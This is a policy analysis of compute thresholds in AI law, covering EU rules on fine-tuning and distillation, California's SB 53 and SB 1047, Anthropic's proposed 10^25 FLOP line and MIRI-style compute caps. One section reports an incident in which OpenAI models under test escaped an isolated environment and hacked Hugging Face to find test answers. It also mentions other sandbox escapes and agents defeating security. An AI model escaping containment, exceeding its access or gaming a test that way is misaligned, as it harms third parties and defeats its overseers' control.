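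The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more operations in a larger model. A fixed number would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed number. Under that bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That threshold is 30% of the compute used to train a model with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27. The fixed rule would therefore have caught proportionally smaller changes as models grew.

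SB 53 sets no separate compute threshold, fractional or fixed, for modifications. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. This seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. Whether it excludes companies that do heavier modification is less clear, because the act refers to modifying a "preceding foundation model".

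The one-third rule keeps most modifiers out of the EU law's scope, and the Commission acknowledges that few companies reached the threshold in 2025. The rule can also cover a small modification while exempting a much larger one. A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model trained with 4 × 10^25 has used an eighth of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider. A company that spends 3 × 10^23 FLOP modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^23 has used half, so it becomes a provider, although it used about a seventeenth as much compute as the first company and modified a much weaker model.

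If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other models. If the first company lacked this information, it would become a provider after all.

A small modification can change a model's abilities far more than its share of the original compute suggests. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on school-level mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. A modification that used as little compute to improve a model's ability to help with weapons would fall far below the one-third threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2% would cover it, but would also cover a great many companies that adapt models for customer service or legal work. *A Framework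 to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, discusses measuring the change in a model's behaviour directly, with compute as one possible proxy.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a small "student" model gets much of its ability from computation already used on a larger "teacher", so the student's own total understates the computation that went into it.

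Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion parameters took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a student model with 20 billion parameters is trained on them, which takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would count both steps, for a total of about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It would not count the teacher's training, which took 40 times as much computation.

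Including the teacher's training would expand the count far more than any other rule discussed here. Every student would start with its teacher's full total, so a model small enough to run on a phone could be above the EU threshold before its own training began. Covering some of these students would be justified, since a student can learn a dangerous ability from its teacher. But the total would be the same for a student that picked up only the teacher's conversational style or its knowledge of cooking. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of the compute behind such a helper model ends up as ability in the final model.

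The guidelines may partly close this gap when the same company trains both models. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model. On that reading, a smaller version of a covered model would stay covered whatever its own compute total, while a student trained by a different company would be judged by its own total, even if the two students had exactly the same abilities.

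### Computation at the time of use

A trained model can often do more if it computes for longer before giving an answer. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and pick the best. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it would succeed at least once in 40% of cases with ten independent attempts and in 92% with fifty. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gains are usually smaller. They also depend on recognising a correct answer, which is fairly easy for someone attacking a computer, because the attack either works or doesn't, but much harder for someone designing a pathogen, who would need a laboratory to find out. Extra inference compute (the computation spent when someone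 uses a model) therefore probably increases the danger of cyberattacks more than that of biological weapons.

None of this appears in the training total, which is the same whether a user allows the model one attempt or a thousand. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, so a hundred such attempts take 2 × 10^17, or one fifty-millionth of the EU threshold. Under the Commission's rules, the compute for those attempts would count if the developer used them as private training data, but not if it sent them to a customer.

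*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance, because developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. But inference compute should not simply be added to the training total, because the sum would mostly reflect how popular the model was. If 50 million people each received 10,000 tokens a day from that model, it would use 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Popularity is relevant to the EU's definition of systemic risk, which includes a model's reach, but it does not show whether the model can help with an attack. The largest amount of compute available for a single task would be a better guide to ability. However, whoever runs the model can change that amount at any time, so a regulator could not rely on a figure given before training.

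*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) proposes separate rules for the use of models instead of counting more computation toward the training threshold. It found no obligation tied to inference compute in the EU Act, the revoked US order or Britain's emerging code, and recommends keeping training thresholds only as a first screen. The paper assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what happens when a model runs, and finds that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. They aren't necessarily ready to serve as regulation. Ansari judges none of them adequate against a determined state that runs its own models, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model.

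Rules of this kind could track danger more closely than any rule based on total training compute, because a company that serves a model can see what people ask it to do. But someone has to monitor individual requests, which intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run. Controls that depend on a commercial provider also stop working once people can download a model and run it on their own computers.

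## Proposals to lower the line in the United States

In the United States, the pressure is to widen coverage beyond the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that California, New York and Illinois all use, while the dispute in Europe is about raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic wants a US federal threshold of 10^25, and a report for California's governor recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. Supporters of wider coverage argue that the present laws miss important models and events. One such event became public in July 2026.

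### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update three definitions that set the law's scope. The updates are meant to make "frontier model" apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The definitions currently use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

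The department's instructions are to write definitions that identify the frontier, with no mention of dangerous abilities. Following the frontier usually means raising the threshold, because the largest training runs keep growing. But McCandlish's disclosure that some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP is a reason to lower it. The department could use the same instructions to justify a higher threshold, a lower one, or a different kind of definition.

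The act also lists criteria the department must consider. Three of them favour compute over tests of ability: a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on the first two but poorly on the third, since most leading developers keep their figures private. The department must also consider other governments' thresholds, and if a federal law or regulation defines the same thing, it must align with that definition as far as is consistent with the act's purposes. A federal threshold of 10^25 would therefore put strong pressure on California to adopt the same number.

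The department stopped taking public comments on the definitions on 1 June 2026, several weeks before the incident that has since dominated the debate. The comments therefore couldn't cover the incident, but the department can still take it into account because it must assess recent developments.

Only California's legislature can change the definitions. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a different governor would have to sign a bill that passed later that year, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. During 2027, the largest runs could grow fivefold and hazard compute could fall by two-thirds, so the new threshold would be a year out of date when it took effect.

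Earlier versions of SB 53 would have allowed faster changes by letting the state's Attorney General issue regulations adjusting which developers the act covered. To reduce opposition, legislators replaced that power with the department's yearly recommendations, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A committee had added the $100 million threshold in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups, according to an earlier Assembly analysis.

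The same round of amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Before that, the bill apparently covered some smaller models. This would have mattered for a company like Anthropic, which probably has models above and below the threshold.

### The regulator's power in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency move the compute line without new legislation. The agency could have set the amount of computing power that made a model "covered" and a separate amount for fine-tuned models. The bill's original numbers would have applied until the agency adopted a regulation.

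The agency could hardly have used this power to lower the line, although it looks much stronger than anything in SB 53. Whatever compute threshold the agency chose, a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune, at market prices for cloud computing. By Clark's 2024 arithmetic, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before allowing for failures. If the agency had set the threshold at 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would have exceeded it, but the law still would not have covered the model because it cost too little to train.

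The cost condition would also have excluded larger runs each year as computing prices fell. If cloud prices have since fallen as fast as chip performance per dollar has risen, $100 million now buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the size of the largest known run. That figure would be half as large if the price per chip-hour were twice what Clark assumed. The agency could have raised the line by regulation, but lowering it far would have required the legislature to change the dollar amounts.

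Newsom objected in his veto message that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same focus but imposes weaker duties.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability. To measure their full ability, the company switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. It kept the models in an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to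 its own test.

OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and Bloomberg reported that there were three in total. The incident drew more attention than earlier escapes from test environments because it harmed another company. Anthropic had disclosed one of those earlier escapes, which involved an early version of its Mythos model.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED reports that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the act's $1 billion threshold. On this account, the models' training compute did not affect whether OpenAI had to report.

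McCandlish says that California's November report instead attributes the gap to the law's reliance on a compute threshold. The two explanations are compatible, because a reporting duty of this kind applies only if the model is a frontier model and the event is a critical safety incident.

The definition of an incident was narrow enough to exclude this one, however much compute was used to train the models. If California had lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP before July and changed nothing else, OpenAI still would not have had to report the incident. Widening the definition alone could have led to a report only if at least one of the three models was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI has not made those figures public.

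So the incident is good evidence that SB 53's reporting duty is too narrow for its purpose, but much weaker evidence that the compute line is too high.

### California's response

Some of the pressure to change SB 53 came from people who had shaped it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though unfinished. In September he called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

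The following month, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Its preamble mentions several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security measures. Newsom told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" for dangerous models that he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also ordered agencies to speed up the implementation of two laws he had just signed on independent verification and auditing of AI systems.

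The report that followed, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists three groups of recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", and companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
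- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The three recommendations give some support to both explanations of the July gap. Wider incident reporting would fix the narrow definition that KQED describes, and standards for all companies would end the dependence on a compute threshold that McCandlish describes. But none of them mentions training compute, so the claim that the report blames the compute line comes only from McCandlish's account of the report.

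Taken literally, "all AI companies" would be the widest scope anyone has seriously proposed, and would include a start-up that trains a small model to read invoices. The agency more likely intends light standards for everyone and heavier duties for a few, because the same announcement describes the independent oversight as applying to "powerful AI models". California would then still need a way to decide which models are powerful, and the listed recommendations don't include one.

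Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, expect California's decisions on implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, but their laws would not change automatically if California changed its threshold, so for a time a developer could face different thresholds in different states.

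### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, before the Hugging Face incident, it called the US threshold of 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. It also asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government. The framework covers a developer that meets two conditions:

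- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The framework targets the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It bases its thresholds on what Anthropic currently understands about the training needed for potentially dangerous models. Its 10^25 figure is therefore a rough estimate of hazard compute, whereas California's review clause is about where the frontier is. The section on scope doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at the number.

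If the 10^25 threshold is meant to track the compute needed to train a dangerous model, it will soon be out of date, because a tenfold cut offsets only one or two years of better methods. The framework recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It calls for safeguards against too much agency discretion, but doesn't specify whether the agency could change the threshold itself or would have to ask Congress. The powers in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ mainly in whether the agency can make that change itself.

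The compute line determines which developers the framework covers, but some of the duties extend to models below it. Every six months, a covered developer would have to publish a risk report on all the models it offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would have to publish a system card (a document describing a model's tests, abilities and limits) only if a new model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in one of the four risk areas, or had materially weaker safeguards.

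In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework into legislative language but left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

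The draft seems to have been less adaptable than the framework. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The draft would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. After criticism, Cimino said this language was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it.

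### Sacks's objection and the money conditions

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the 10^25 threshold the day after Politico's report. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but argued that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

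Sacks is roughly right about the compute. His figure for leading models matches the best guess for the largest runs, and even the largest run with a public estimate used 50 times the proposed threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP probably costs less than $10 million today, which many start-ups can afford. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no other condition would therefore cover many companies far smaller than OpenAI or Google.

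But another condition in the framework excludes most of the companies Sacks describes. The table below shows how the framework and SB 53 would apply to five hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Money | Under SB 53 | Under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion AI revenue | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million AI revenue; $100 million AI research | Not covered | Not covered |
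| Rich new laboratory | 5 × 10^25 | No revenue; $1.5 billion AI research | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up with one very large run | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million AI revenue; $400 million AI research | Basic transparency duties | Not covered |
| Oil company with an AI division | 2 × 10^26 | $100 billion total revenue; $20 million AI revenue; $300 million AI research | All duties | Not covered |

The framework would not cover the ordinary start-up in the second row. It would also be more lenient than SB 53 towards the last two developers. SB 53 puts some duties on anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, however small the company, and its revenue test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. If Congress adopted the framework's conditions and overrode the state laws, as the October draft would have, those two developers would lose duties they have now.

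Sacks's argument would be stronger against a change to SB 53 itself. If California lowered the act's threshold to 10^25 operations and changed nothing else, every small company that trained a model above the new threshold would have to publish transparency reports.

Sacks could still be right about "eventually". A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue that tripled it every year would pass $500 million in about two years. The framework adjusts that threshold only for inflation, not for the industry's growth, so it would cover more companies as AI companies grew. But each would have at least half a billion dollars in AI revenue and could afford a compliance department. The rule seems unlikely to cover most of Silicon Valley unless most companies there reached that size and trained large models.

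The framework might also cover companies that only fine-tune other developers' models. It applies to companies that "develop AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP", but does not specify whether fine-tuning counts. Suppose a software company with $600 million in AI revenue downloads a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it. The company is covered only if the total includes the original developer's training. Including that training would bring in many companies that sell AI products but have never trained a large model from scratch, so a bill would have to specify whether it counts.

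The two sides also mean different things by distance from the frontier. Sacks measures it in compute, but Anthropic's recent models suggest that compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. A developer with $500 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might be far behind or very efficient.

Anthropic has responded to the charge that it is protecting itself by saying that a 10^25 line would cover more of its own models. This is very likely true, given how many of this year's Claude models are below 10^26, but the company hasn't disclosed how many of them are above 10^25.

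But this reply doesn't address Sacks's argument that large companies can bear the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. That argument holds even if the rule covers every model Anthropic makes. Anthropic already publishes system cards and tests its models for most of these risks, so the additional work would probably be modest. The better answer to Sacks is the money condition, which exempts small developers.

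A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP with about 1% of that budget, so nearly any company that meets the money condition and trains its own general-purpose models will exceed the compute threshold. The rule therefore comes close to covering all the large general-purpose models that these companies train. Based on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the newly covered American developers would include Meta and Nvidia, unless they have since trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

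### Whether missed cases push the line down

The campaign for a lower threshold began before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic proposed 10^25 in June, and its stated reason was the training compute that dangerous models require. After the incident, California's government focused on what developers must report and how the state could stop a dangerous model. The incident has since become an argument for a lower threshold.

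A law based on Anthropic's June framework could also have had a threshold ten times lower than California's and still not required a report of the July escape. Like SB 53, the framework counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July escape might have met that description, but a lawyer could easily argue that it didn't. According to Hashim, the October draft did include ways of handling a failure of containment, presumably because of what had happened since June.

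Covering some other missed models would require more than a tenfold cut in the threshold. Shortly after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that it would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. DeepSeek built them on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold Anthropic proposes. To cover such a model by compute alone, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and compute doesn't measure how weak a model's safeguards are, which was the problem in this case.

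No American compute threshold has been lowered yet. The three state laws remain at 10^26 operations, and California's first formal recommendations are due within weeks. The most effective opposition has come from concern about costs for small companies. In 2025 this concern led California's legislators to add a minimum-revenue condition and then raise that minimum fivefold, rather than raise the compute threshold. Anthropic's framework combines a lower compute threshold with a similar revenue condition, which suggests that future compromises may lower the compute threshold but apply the rule only to companies with high revenue.

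Developers' duties have grown faster than the scope of the rules. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. Anthropic's framework adds outside evaluators and several ways for a government to block a model. California's November report goes further, with state standards, emergency shutdowns and a possible cap on recursive self-improvement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would let the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime and block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

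So far, the scope of proposals and the duties they impose have risen and fallen together. In 2025, amendments to SB 53 removed the audits and narrowed the set of covered developers. In 2026, after a summer of incidents, most new proposals call for stronger duties, and California's report and Anthropic's framework would also cover models that SB 53 leaves out. The simplest explanation is that both scope and duties depend on how worried politicians are. Anthropic's October draft is a partial exception. It kept a low compute threshold, according to Sacks, but would have let the government block a model only through a federal court, and only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

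A trade-off could still appear as the duties become more burdensome. If a law wrongly covers a harmless model, a transparency report means some paperwork for the developer, whereas a licensing requirement could delay it by months. The draft SAFE AI Act would go beyond licensing by letting a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Under such a law, a developer just above the line could lose the right to make its next model much larger.

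## When the line marks a ban or a state monopoly

A ban that wrongly covers a harmless model stops the developer from building it at all, and a public monopoly lets only a government or a group of governments build it. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a ban than under a reporting law, where regulators lose a warning. A ban meant to keep everyone from gaining an ability fails if a single developer gains it.

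These costs pull the line in opposite directions, and for anyone who expects a catastrophe the downward pull is much stronger. Let p be the chance that a training run of a given size produces a catastrophically dangerous model, H the harm such a model would do, and K the cost of blocking a harmless run. Banning runs of that size is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × K

If H is 10,000 times K, the ban is worthwhile whenever p is above about 1 in 10,000. On its supporters' assumptions, the ban could block almost 10,000 harmless models for each dangerous one and still be worthwhile, so they would deliberately choose an over-inclusive line. Critics who put H lower or K higher would choose a higher line, and measurements of training compute can't settle that disagreement.

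### A global cap

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The main limits are:

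- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal, and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
- Nobody may keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

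The cap is 1/500 of the largest known training run, and a run at the cap would cost about $1 million by Clark's 2024 arithmetic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. Its post-training alone used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit for that stage. The monitored band starts at a tenth of the compute that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. The coalition would therefore control nearly all general-purpose training from the first day, before any drift. Scher and colleagues make exceptions for specific applications, such as self-driving cars.

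The draft sets low thresholds because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. To deal with this uncertainty, it presumes that unauthorised development that breaks the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The coalition can change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and its technical body can change the list of activities that count as dangerous.

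### A consortium with sole rights

Two years earlier, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one international institution the sole right to train advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training above a compute line and require cloud companies to block it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. They also described a version with two lines, in which governments audit runs above a "Frontier Threshold" and by default prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold".

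These proposals would lower the line over time as algorithms improve. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same consortium along with a global compute cap, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Under the MIRI draft, a lower cap binds every party equally. Under MAGIC, each cut reserves for the consortium more models that other developers could previously build. An institution that advises on the line would then have an interest in lowering it, even if its staff acted in good faith. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing the benefits among member states, which might make the monopoly fairer but wouldn't reduce what it covers.

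A public project could instead work under a line that rises with the frontier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies that would carry out frontier training runs and eventually absorb the remaining projects. In Belfield's account, the line for regulatory scrutiny starts at 10^26 FLOP and rises over time, so that it affects only a few systems. Smaller developers would keep their freedom, but they could also reproduce any dangerous ability once the line had risen above the compute needed for it. Belfield accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly.

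### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would reach frontier models without a compute line. A summary from Sanders's office defines superintelligence by ability instead. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

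The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system, even inside a company, if it has any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, lists the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

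Reason argues that the ban would cover today's frontier models, because the sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research. This seems right on a literal reading of the bill. A court might decide that present models only assist with research, but the ban could still apply because a model needs only one of the six traits to be illegal. Unless the bill's full wording sets a higher bar, the deception trait could extend the ban well below the frontier, since quite small chatbots can mislead people. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors evidently intend a narrower ban.

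The bill seems to show that drift in a compute line is only one way for a law to cover the whole frontier. Lawmakers can also cover it at once by listing abilities that all leading models share, even if hazard compute never falls. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, but when an interviewer asked how that ban would work, he referred back to the broader bill.

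### How a narrow mandate could become control of all training

The following is the argument that a ban or monopoly based on compute will expand into general control of frontier AI training. "Custodian" means whichever government or consortium enforces the line.

1. The custodian has a mandate to keep a particular dangerous ability out of other hands.
2. Its only test of whether a training run could produce that ability is the amount of compute.
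3. Hazard compute falls as methods and data improve.
4. The custodian therefore has to keep lowering the line, because otherwise others could legally build the dangerous model beneath it.
5. The custodian ends up controlling all frontier training, and later ordinary training as well.

The evidence is strongest for the fall in hazard compute, although the compute needed for a particular hazard may fall more slowly than the average.

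The custodian may not have to lower the line for some time, because the line can start with a safety margin. If it starts m times below hazard compute, and efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the margin lasts

t = ln m / ln a

years. The MIRI plan allows people to keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If that assumption is right, even the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, did not produce a dangerous model. Better methods may have lowered hazard compute since then, so suppose that it is now 10^26. A cap of 10^24 would then have a margin of 100, which would last 4.2 years at a = 3 and two years at a = 10. After that, the cap would take as long again to fall to 10^22, the level below which the draft originally left developers alone.

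The margin delays the drift, but it would ban every general-purpose model between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP from the start. On these figures, none of those models would be catastrophically dangerous with today's methods.

Someone also has to notice that hazard compute has fallen. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect better methods to make any fixed line obsolete soon. They propose an expert panel that would adjust the line when a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They prefer broad tests because tests for specific dangers can miss dangers nobody has thought of. But this method would lower the line whenever models needed less compute to reach the same general ability, even if the compute needed for a weapon hadn't changed.

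The claim that compute is the only test is the easiest to challenge, but it is close to true for general-purpose models, the ones most in dispute. The MIRI draft also uses approvals, a list of permitted training techniques and exceptions for narrow applications, and MAGIC would leave narrow AI alone. These provisions could exempt a medical imaging model or a self-driving car, but not a general-purpose model that lacks the dangerous ability, because above the line its training compute alone makes it illegal.

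So the argument is right about frontier training, though for a simpler reason than drift. Both proposals start with a line far below the largest runs. The argument's prediction about ordinary training is less certain, because it requires the custodian to keep lowering the line for several years and to be able to enforce it at each new level.

### A temporary mandate

One reply is that the custodian needs its powers only until AI is safe. Over a six-month pause, hazard compute would fall by a factor of 1.7 at a = 3 and about 3 at a = 10, so even a modest margin would cover the drop. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a temporary pause as a stopgap before more permanent rules. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would make a training line unnecessary.

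MIRI has in mind a much longer halt, which Scher and colleagues think could last decades. They think a five-year pause might not be enough. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want), expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Nobody knows when researchers will meet conditions like these. In ten years at a = 3, hazard compute would fall about 59,000-fold. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need 1.7 × 10^21, which one H100 chip could perform in about 24 days.

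The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules, according to the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly the department could write those rules. Afterwards, developers would need its approval to release a model to the public.

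A mandate is most credibly temporary when it has a fixed end date, but a fixed date is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the ban. If alignment is still unsolved on that date, the reasoning that justified the ban will also justify extending it.

### Restrictions on research

The custodian could also try to stop hazard compute from falling. If restrictions on research cut *a* from 3 to 1.2, a hundredfold margin would last about 25 years instead of 4.2. This would remove most of the pressure to lower the line, which is why Scher and colleagues include such restrictions even though they think banning research is normally a bad idea.

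They worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress. A single invention can use up years of margin without warning, and they cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need an amount of compute far below any line.

But the mandate then extends beyond large computers to researchers and their ideas. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes model designs, training algorithms, ways of splitting work between chips, and the selection and generation of data. A researcher could work on many of these with few chips or none. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and inspectors would check that approved runs used only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to affect thousands or tens of thousands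 of people, and say they should be as narrow as possible. But much of the recent gain in efficiency has come from better data, so restrictions that exempted data work would miss an important source of progress.

MAGIC's own research would also pose a risk. Its scientists would look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models, because these might be easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if these techniques leaked, others could apply them to the largest models and make them much more capable. They therefore propose vetting MAGIC's research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

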